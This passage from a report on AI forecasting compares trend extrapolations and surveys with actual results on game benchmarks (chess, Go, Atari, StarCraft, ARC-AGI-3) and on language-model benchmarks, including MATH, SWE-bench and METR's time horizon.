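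The simplest date-based method fits a separate S-curve to each benchmark. Another combines the benchmarks into a common factor, extends that factor in a straight line, and converts it back into a score on each benchmark. A third uses Elo ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two models' answers.

| Intermediate step | Error when forecasting by date | Error when forecasting by computation |
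|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Common factor | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Elo rating | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |

These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight. Using the common factor as an intermediate step cuts the error by a third when predicting single benchmarks from dates. But going from computation to Elo as an intermediate step made the error much larger. These figures are uncertain because few models in each group had record scores.

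A larger set of tasks is not always easier to predict than a single task. In a different kind of test, *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) predicted a large language model's results from those of smaller models, scoring each model by the probability it gave to the correct answers. The prediction for the average of 30 tasks was off by 1.0% of the true value, while predictions for the individually listed tasks were off by between 0.3% and 8.4%. The error was smaller for the average than for all but five of the listed tasks.

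Heineman and colleagues' forecast of the average score on six mathematics tasks was off by 11.3%, more than for either of the two tasks they list separately. The error fell to 2.3% when they averaged several late snapshots of each small model instead of using only the final one, so much of the original error came from noise in the small models' scores. Leaving out noisy parts of a benchmark can also help. They distinguished better models from worse ones more reliably with 16 selected MMLU subjects than with the full test.

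### Recent tests of lead time

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) used models' scores on one year's questions to predict the same models' scores on a later year's, for 19 models and 12 sets of dated questions. The errors grew with each additional year between the two, from one year to eight, and the largest errors grew the most. These are not errors in forecasting record scores, because the models stayed the same and only the age of the questions changed.

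On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the error more than doubled when the lead time grew from 1 month to 12. A random walk without drift would multiply the error by √12, or about 3.5. Random variation in each month's score may slow the growth, because it adds about the same amount of error at every lead time.

Thomas and colleagues also found that repeating last year's score gives about a third less error than averaging all earlier years. This supports starting a forecast from the latest value, as the random walk does. In the monthly data, every method that extended the series, including a straight line, did even better.

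Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how long an upper limit on scores stays valid. For each amount of training computation, they drew a line that 98% of models should stay below, then checked it on models from the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the line was within 2 percentage points of the target, which allows up to 4% of models above the line, twice as many as intended. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models scored higher with the same computation, so lines based on older models were too low even a few months ahead.

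Three-year forecasts are much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and extends it to October 2028. Converted into a time horizon, the forecast is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is nearly symmetric in weeks but not in ratios, since its low end is 6.5 times lower than the central forecast and its high end is only 1.8 times higher. If the logarithm of the time horizon follows a random walk, a miss by a factor of 6.5 is equally likely in either direction, so a forecaster using that model who considers 2.6 weeks possible should also consider about 110 weeks possible.

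## Game benchmarks on which progress was steady, stalled or jumped

Chess has about forty years of ratings from before a machine beat the world champion. Go also has decades of data, with a jump near the end. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, StarCraft and the 2026 benchmark ARC-AGI-3 had little or no trend to extrapolate before the decisive results.

### Chess

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which has no maximum. Only the difference between two players' ratings affects the predicted result. A player rated d points above the opponent is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the game points, with a draw worth half a point. That is 64% for a lead of 100, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400.

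*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the best chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. Progress was smooth except in the last five years of the data. To estimate when a machine would beat the world champion, a forecaster only needed to compare this trend with the ratings of the best human players, which were almost flat.

In *Computer Chess*, an article for the magazine Dr. Dobb's, L. Stephen Coles drew trend lines for the chess ratings of computers and humans. Grace dates his chart to 1994. On it, computers gained 40 points a year and humans gained 2, so the lines met in 1997 at a rating of about 2,820. Coles said that connecting the dots with a ruler was easy, but that the straight line could bend into an S-curve if some resource became scarce. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, according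 to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

Other forecasters did worse. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a discussion in an online chess newsgroup, repeats earlier forecasts of when a computer would beat the world champion, taken from a book by David Levy and Monty Newborn. In 1986, Levy extrapolated computers' ratings from 1967–1985 and got 1994. At a computer chess championship in 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players each named a year. The median was about 2000, and the mean was 2005, excluding anyone who said "never". Levy himself said 2014, twenty years later than his extrapolation.

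Robert Hyatt, a Cray Blitz programmer, predicted 2000 in that poll but had moved his forecast to 2010–2020 by the 1993 discussion. He had spent two years on the single problem of how a program should judge an isolated pawn with a clear path forward. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and he could tell the cases apart much better than his program could.

| Forecast | Made in | Method | Year of the machine's win | Error |
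|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | judgment | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy | 1986 | line through ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Poll, median | 1989 | judgment | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Poll, mean | 1989 | judgment | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Hyatt | 1993 | judgment | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |
| Coles | about 1994 | line through ratings | 1997 | none |
| Coles | about 1994 | IBM's hardware plans | 1994 | 3 years early |

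The poll's median forecast was as accurate as Levy's line, but its lead time was three years shorter. Hyatt knew far more about chess programs than a trend line can show, but his forecast was the least accurate of those made after 1957.

The last row is an earlier date that Coles considered in the same article. IBM was planning a version of Deep Blue with 1,000 processors that could examine a billion positions a second, and some people expected it to be about 500 points stronger than any human. Coles therefore thought that the real date might be 1994. Adjusting for IBM's plans made a good forecast worse. The machine that won in 1997 examined about 200 million positions a second and was at best slightly stronger than Kasparov.

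Coles was also lucky to get the exact year. The strongest program he mentions was rated just over 2,550. If he had started from that rating in 1993 and kept his two slopes, the lines would have met around 2000. The match was also a rough measurement. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, with a standard error of about 100. The lines were closing at 38 points a year, so that error equals more than two and a half years of progress.

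After the match, Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand but not clearly above them. According to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best machine's rating didn't pass the best human's until 2006, so by that measure Coles's forecast was nine years early.

The way chess programs search a tree of possible moves offers a fairly simple explanation for the straight line. Levy and Newborn estimated that a program must be six times as fast to search one level deeper. An extra level was worth about 200 points for weaker programs and, by Coles's account, about 100 for those above master level. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) charts a rise from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. Over the history of computer chess, the number of move sequences that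 machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. If that growth covers the same 41 years, the number doubled every 21 months and grew sixfold every four and a half years, enough to search one level deeper.

At 200 points per level, this growth in speed alone would add 44 points a year, leaving almost nothing for better programs, which Grace finds implausible. At 100 points per level, it would add 22 points a year, about half of the actual rise, which fits her rough estimate that hardware accounted for half of the progress. Either way, exponential growth in speed produces a straight line on the Elo scale, and computers kept getting faster at a steady rate for decades.

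*benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a later test with Stockfish, a leading free chess program. Affordable computers became about eight times as fast between 2013 and 2021. Running the 2013 version on hardware eight times as fast closed 189 points of its gap to the newer version. This is 30% or 50% of the gap, depending on which of two estimates one uses.

The largest jump in chess ratings on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list came in 2008, when the best program gained about four years' worth of progress at once. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. In 2008 a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the association also moved to faster computers. The faster computers raised the average program's rating by 120 points, equal to 2.4 years of progress at the usual rate.

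Deep Rybka 3 also produced a jump on two lists that had not changed their hardware. Grace found no further progress between that jump and 2013. A forecaster who extended the usual trend from the new rating would have been about 250 points too high after five years. Continuing the old line would have been much more accurate.

### Go

Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is an extra move that the weaker player gets at the start, worth roughly one amateur rank, or dan. The record was less smooth over periods of a few years. In the Ing Challenge, which ran until 2000, the best program played strong teenagers with a head start. The head start it needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point didn't change for three years. The organizers changed the handicap in steps of two stones, which accounts for some of the unevenness.

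In a February 2016 post, Brundage compared several forecasts of when a program would beat the best Go players. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and got a date four years away. In early 2015, the games researcher Michael Bowling told Brundage that it would take five years at most. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, thought it would take another ten years.

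DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Yamashita's date was therefore about a year early. But progress had slowed after 2011, and anyone who redrew the line in 2014 would probably have predicted a later date. AlphaGo's jump roughly made up for the slowdown, so the older forecast was more accurate than an updated one would have been.

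Brundage argued that the jump was smaller than it looked, because AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than its rivals. The smallest version that DeepMind tested used 48 CPUs and one GPU. Its rating was about 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and its rating was well over 3,000. Hardware alone produced this lead of 800 points, which corresponds to winning 99% of games.

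Going from one graphics processor to 280 takes about eight doublings, so each doubling added roughly 100 points. Grace had reported about the same gain for Go programs from 2008 and 2011, although the gain shrank with each further doubling. By this rough comparison, AlphaGo gained an ordinary amount of playing strength from each doubling, but DeepMind used an unusual amount of hardware at once. DeepMind also had 15–20 people on the project, while individuals, pairs and small university groups had written most of the earlier programs.

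However, the trend was probably about to steepen even without DeepMind's budget. AlphaGo still outperformed every earlier program when DeepMind switched off its search through possible moves and let its neural networks choose directly. Neural networks were also quickly improving other programs. One built by one or two people at Facebook rose by two to three dan in a few months, which would have taken two or three years at the old rate.

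By 2017 the algorithms had clearly improved as well. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. Running on four of Google's specialized chips, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol using 48. This doesn't tell us how much of the 2015 jump came from hardware, because AlphaGo Zero was a substantially different program.

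Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage charted AlphaGo's rating against the number of graphics processors it used, instead of the date. He extended the line to allow for about five minutes of thinking per move, compared with two seconds in DeepMind's tests, and got a rating of roughly 3,500, about Lee's level. He gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and a 90% chance that whoever won would do so by 4–1 or 5–0. AlphaGo won 4–1, in line with both forecasts. Silver and colleagues later rated the version that played Lee at 3,739, fairly close to Brundage's estimate, but this doesn't show that his line was right, because DeepMind had also improved the program in the months before the match.

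### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores nothing until they climb down a ladder, swing across on a rope, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key. Researchers call such rewards sparse. A learning agent improves by repeating whatever raised its score, so if its random early play never reaches the key, it has nothing to learn from.

Suppose, for example, that reaching the key takes 20 correct decisions in a row. An agent that gets each one right half the time will succeed about once in a million attempts. At 70% per decision it succeeds in 0.08% of attempts, at 80% in 1.2% and at 90% in 12%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and almost all of its improvement comes at the end. Once the agent has found the key a few times, it can also learn the route directly, which makes the jump even steeper.

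In late 2015, Schaul and colleagues' best agent was still at 0% on this game. By January 2017, Brundage knew of scores around 75% of the human reference. He gave a 70% chance that the record would pass 120% during 2017. A straight line through the two earlier results would also pass 120% that year, but he doesn't say that he drew one.

Nothing reliably reached 120% that year. Brundage later noticed that one run in a 2016 paper by Bellemare had already scored well above that, but researchers could not reproduce the score with other random seeds. His forecast hadn't specified whether an average or a single best run would count. On the most generous reading, it was already true when he made it, but he marked it as false because researchers usually report averages.

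The breakthrough came in October 2018, about ten months later than Brundage had forecast. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave their agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. They trained one neural network to predict the output of another, which had random, fixed weights. The predictions are good for screens the agent has seen often and bad for new ones, so they used the prediction error as the bonus. This rewards the agent for exploring long before it finds any points. The agent averaged 8,152 points, or 171% of the human reference of 4,753.

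Three months later, *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reported an average of more than 43,000 points, about 900% of the human reference. Its algorithm keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. In this phase, it could return by restoring a saved game state, which earlier agents had not been allowed to do. It then trained a separate agent to play the routes reliably without saved states.

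The best average had gone from 0% to roughly 75%, stayed below 120% for another year and then passed 171% and 900% within a few months. Drawing a better curve would not have helped Brundage much. In January 2017 it would have been more useful to know whether anyone had a reliable way to make an agent explore, and the scores were only weak evidence of that.

### StarCraft

StarCraft is a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Brundage made two forecasts about it in January 2017, neither based on a numerical trend.

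Brundage gave a 60% chance that one of the three best programs in that year's annual bot tournament would use deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. Researchers in Alberta had some promising early results, but the technique had played little or no part in the competition until then. The program that came fourth used it. Only the top three counted, so the forecast failed just as it would have if no deep-learning program had entered. Brundage pointed out that there had been progress on parts of the game, and that his loose wording might have let him count the forecast as true.

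He also gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional player by the end of 2018. It was too early to grade this forecast when he reviewed his predictions in January 2018. On January 24, 2019, DeepMind announced in *AlphaStar: Mastering the Real-Time Strategy Game StarCraft II* that its program had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. The matches took place in December 2018, so the forecast came true, but someone grading it from public information on January 1, 2019 would have marked it false. His Brier score is the same either way, because he had said 50%.

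The matches were easier for AlphaStar than a normal game. They took place on one map, with one of the game's three races, and AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. Komincz won a further game in January against a version that had to use the camera. But Brundage had asked only for a win against a professional, and had said he didn't know which kind of match would be the best test. In October 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, described a version with a camera-like view that played all three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players.

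A curve based on the bot tournament would not have helped forecast AlphaStar's performance. The tournament used the original StarCraft of 1998, AlphaStar played the 2010 sequel, and DeepMind didn't enter the tournament. AlphaStar learned first from recorded human games and then from a league of agents that played one another, with up to 200 years of game time per agent. None of the tournament's regular entrants had resources on that scale.

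### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026, to test how efficiently AI systems learn unfamiliar games. Each game has several levels on a grid of colored cells. The player gets no instructions and must find out by trial and error what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

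Under the rules at launch, the foundation scored each level by dividing a human baseline for the number of actions by the number the agent took, then squaring the result. An agent that took twice as many actions as the baseline therefore got a quarter of the credit. An agent that finished every level would score 0.5% if it took 14 times as many actions as the baseline, 30% at 1.8 times and 63% at 1.26 times. Real agents also fail levels, but the example shows how squaring can turn an eightfold gain in efficiency into a sixtyfold rise in the score.

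The best AI system at the benchmark's release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the April revision of the paper. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 3, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The next table extrapolates from the first two scores to September 3. The middle column uses the benchmark's release as the date of the first score, and the right-hand column uses February 5, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100%.

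| Curve | First score dated March 25 | First score dated February 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 37% |
| Exponential | 121% | 82% |
| Logistic | 66% | 56% |
| Actual score | 62.7% | 62.7% |

If the first score dates from March, the logistic curve is only 3 points too high and the exponential gives an impossible score. If it dates from February, the logistic is 7 points too low and the exponential gives a possible score. February is a reasonable choice because the other two scores date from about when their models came out. Measured in log-odds, growth after July seems to have slowed by about 10% with the March date, but sped up by about a quarter with the February date.

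A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling will pass exactly through any two rising scores below it, so its success here is weak evidence. The lead time was also only 41 days. On the day of the release, the scores showed no trend to extend, so nobody could have used them to forecast the rise from 0.50% to 30.16%. A logistic curve through the July and September scores reaches 90% in late October 2026, which provides a further test.

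The foundation published a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9%. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it can remember. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies, and the 99.9% comes from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 33 points that the record on the Standard harness gained between July and September. A chart that mixed scores from both harnesses would make the benchmark look finished.

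### Conditions for a steady curve

| | Tasks | Partial credit | Growth of inputs | Ceiling | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | one game | yes | steady | none known | mostly stable |
| Go | one game | yes | sudden in 2015 | none known | stable, but hardware varied |
| Montezuma's Revenge | one game | very little at first | new methods at irregular times | far above the human reference | saved states sometimes allowed |
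| StarCraft | one game | none for rank or a match win | sudden in 2018 | first place or a win | different versions and views of the game |
| ARC-AGI-3 | many games | yes, but squared | not clear from the scores | 100% | two harnesses |

The number of tasks in a benchmark doesn't explain well which of these scores were predictable. Chess is a single game and had the steadiest curve, while the average over ARC-AGI-3's many games rose by 62 points in less than six months. Having many tasks should make a benchmark more predictable because errors on different tasks partly cancel, but a chess rating already averages over many games against different opponents. In ARC-AGI-3, every game requires the player to work out the rules without instructions, so a system that gets better at this will probably improve on many games at once.

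Whether a benchmark gives partial credit seems to matter more. A slightly better chess program wins slightly more often, so its rating rises, but a slightly better agent at Montezuma's Revenge may still never reach the key. The StarCraft forecasts had the same problem, because fourth place earned no credit. Where a benchmark gives no partial credit, a forecaster could look for a measure that improves gradually, such as the number of rooms an agent reaches.

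But partial credit didn't keep progress steady in Go, even though its ratings are as fine-grained as those in chess and programs had improved by a stone a year for decades. The main difference was that chess programs got steadily faster hardware, with Deep Blue as a partial exception, while in Go a large company suddenly put far more hardware and people into a field of small teams. Simon made a related point when Coles asked him about his failed chess forecast. He still considered it valid because he had meant ten years of work by many more researchers than the problem attracted.

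The ceiling mattered only for ARC-AGI-3. In the other games, programs passed human performance without slowing down. Brundage noticed this in the AlphaGo data, where more hardware alone raised one program from amateur to professional strength.

A forecaster can check the scoring rules and partial credit in advance, but often can't know whether a well-funded lab is about to enter, so it is hard to predict whether progress on a benchmark will resemble progress in chess or in Go. Five well-known cases are also too few to measure how much each condition matters, and they are not a random sample. Grace warns that the problems that attract attention may be those with unusually fast or slow progress.

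## Forecasts of language-model benchmarks checked against results

Language-model benchmarks offer a second test of extrapolation. Unlike the Atari benchmark, most have a maximum score of 100%, and many more people have published forecasts for them. Hardly any of these forecasters drew a line by eye. Some fitted curves, and most of the others answered surveys. A survey records what informed people expected, but it tests extrapolation only if the respondents extended a trend.

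### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a survey on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the highest score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025. They had almost no trend to extend for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, because few models had been tested on it and the best score was 6.9%.

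| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had expected the MATH record to reach 52% in 2025, but it reached 50.3% in 2022. A forecasting group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500 did little better: 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for the 2026 MATH record.

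The 50.3% score came out on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if it had come due a day earlier. When a record jumps like this, the accuracy of a forecast for a fixed date depends partly on luck.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour looking at past trends and listing possible improvements, such as better prompts and more training data, so the forecasts combined extrapolation with judgment. The result on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again gave a range for MMLU that was far too low, although they had an extra month of information.

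As with Atari, the record depended on the rules. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count such scores, because many of the problems come from exams that ban calculators.

### The Metaculus tournament

Metaculus combines many people's forecasts into one, much like a survey. In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the site, with lead times from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

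The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks. It overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of published papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. These errors canceled out over all 69 questions, so the crowd looked unbiased overall. The largest misses on computing power came from a rise in the price of graphics processors, which Prieto thinks was probably due to shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

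Prieto found no sign that forecasts about two years ahead did worse than those less than a year ahead. His test was weak, so this is only weak evidence against the earlier finding that errors grow with lead time. Assuming he measured lead time in days, his 95% interval includes changes in the score of about 0.7 a year in either direction, which is as large as the average score (0.70). The scoring method may also hide growing errors, because it compares the probability the crowd gave to the outcome with a uniform distribution over the question's range, and longer-term questions may have wider ranges.

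A score of 0.70 means that the crowd typically gave the outcome about 1.6 times the probability that the uniform distribution did. The average score for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times the probability. Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, called the comparison somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known.

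### The survey for 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. It asked for the records at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks:

- RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real projects.
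- Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.
- OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems.

The research organization Epoch AI reviewed the 421 respondents' answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 during the survey, which changed some of the starting values.

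| Benchmark | Record at the start | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change, even when the no-change forecast starts from the records after o3. The difference was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was 7 points too high and the no-change forecast was 9 points too low.

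Percentage points make the SWE-bench miss look smaller than it was, because the score was already high. Measured as odds of solving a problem, the median forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7 on SWE-bench, and too low by a factor of 1.8 on OSWorld and 2.8 on Cybench. The OSWorld comparison is less reliable than the others because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and a tenth of them depend on live web data.

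The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the result among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The 40% figure combines the two groups. The 24% starting value was also OpenAI's own measurement, whereas the result came from Epoch AI, whose best measurement for o3 was 18.7%. The writer of the review made a similar mistake in May 2025, when he expected FrontierMath to pass 50% by the end of the year. He later thought he had given too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

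Epoch AI gives two likely reasons for the Cybench miss, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts. Some called the benchmark hard and didn't extend its past trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test because they would bring more scrutiny. The second group was forecasting what companies would publish as well as what their models could do, and both affect any forecast of published scores.

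The respondents judged their own uncertainty better than Brundage had. Many gave 80% intervals, and the share that contained the result ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Across the five benchmarks, it was about 81% of 684 intervals. But all of these intervals depend on only five results, so they are much weaker evidence than 684 independent forecasts would be. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, and the 86% share reported for that benchmark may be based on the earlier figure.

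Some respondents overlooked the ceiling. The best possible average on RE-Bench is about 1.82, but a few of them forecast more.

### Fitted curves for the same benchmarks

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published fitted curves for three of the five benchmarks, which can be compared directly with the survey. They fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models by release date, and an S-curve that converts a model's Elo rating into a benchmark score. To forecast scores for January 2026, they extended the line to that date and converted the resulting rating into a score. They chose Elo partly because almost every leading model had a rating and ratings have no ceiling.

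Scores on SWE-bench Verified depend on the harness, as they do on ARC-AGI-3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the benchmark with Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for the simple harness and 87% for the best public ones. Only the 87% forecast can be compared with the record. For RE-Bench, they had scores only from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best results from each model.

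| Benchmark | Fitted curve, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the curve and the survey gave nearly the same forecasts. This casts doubt on Epoch AI's suggestion that respondents were wrong about Cybench because they didn't extrapolate. Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate, and their forecast was still 16 points too low. In their earlier tests of this method on older data, the typical error was 9.5 points, but some of those forecasts were for only two months ahead.

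On RE-Bench, the curve did far worse than the survey and only a little better than assuming no change from 0.61. The curve was fitted mostly to models released before reasoning models such as o3, which use much more computation while answering. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the older models and METR's light tuning could make their forecasts too low. The survey respondents could take o3 into account without waiting for enough scores to fit a new curve. However, the result is not fully comparable with either forecast because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks.

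Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when the RE-Bench score would reach 1, the level of human experts. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The score reached 1 by the end of 2025, about a year before their best guess but inside the interval. The interval spans almost eight years, which reflects the lack of data but makes it of little use for planning. It also allowed much more room for a late result than for an early one like this.

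### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is not capped at 100%, so it is more like the Atari median than an exam score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. That doubling time comes from a fitted exponential curve.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. If the time horizon doubled every 207 days, the best model in late November 2025 would reach about 150 minutes. METR (2026) estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released at that time, with a confidence interval of 170–729. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1 and fell just below the interval.

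Both measurements come from a revised set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. On the original set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes, which gives a forecast of 140 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its measured horizon was 289 minutes, with an interval of 110–1,268. The forecast was too low by about the same factor as on the revised set, but it falls inside the interval, which is wider on the original set.

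A miss of this size isn't surprising for a quantity that grows so fast. In Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs, technologies that improved faster also had larger random shocks. If the same relation held here, an 80% forecast interval nine months ahead would extend by a factor of about 2.9 in either direction, even for a forecaster who knew the true trend.

A forecaster in early 2025 could also have chosen a steeper line. METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The next table extends each of these trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes.

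| Doubling time | Late November 2025 | Early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 150 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| 5 months | 210 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 4 months | 280 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| 3 months | 480 minutes | 14 hours |
| Measured | 320 minutes (170–729) | about 12 hours (5–66) |

The February 2026 measurement, reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, is for Claude Opus 4.6. A line through the most recent points would have been more accurate on both dates than one through all the data since 2019. In early 2025, though, the faster trend could easily have been noise. The intervals are also too wide to distinguish a doubling every three months from one every four.

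*METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If that is right, the steeper line, like an Atari curve that rose because agents trained on more frames, depends on an increase in training that can't continue at the same rate. Companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly only while it is a small part of their computing budgets.

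### How the new tasks changed the slope

The new task set also made past progress look faster. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend line steeper.

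| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changes because METR didn't retest the pre-2023 models and used their old estimates in both columns. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised trend describes a slightly different quantity. Most of the speed-up after 2024 was already visible on the original tasks, where the doubling time fell from 196 days to 109.

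METR revised its estimates again in March 2026 to correct a statistical mistake. The correction lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Even if Claude Opus 4.5's estimate fell by the full 20%, it would still be 256 minutes, well above the forecast of 150.

### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it many tasks of different lengths and fitting a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The curve shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. This works well if the model fails at many of the long tasks. If it succeeds at nearly all of them, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures.

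On May 8, 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, so its interval reaches 66 hours. The chart's ceiling therefore comes from the test and doesn't indicate how good a model can become.

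The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Errors in these times probably make the best models' 50% time horizons look too long. METR's March analysis suggests a correction of about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

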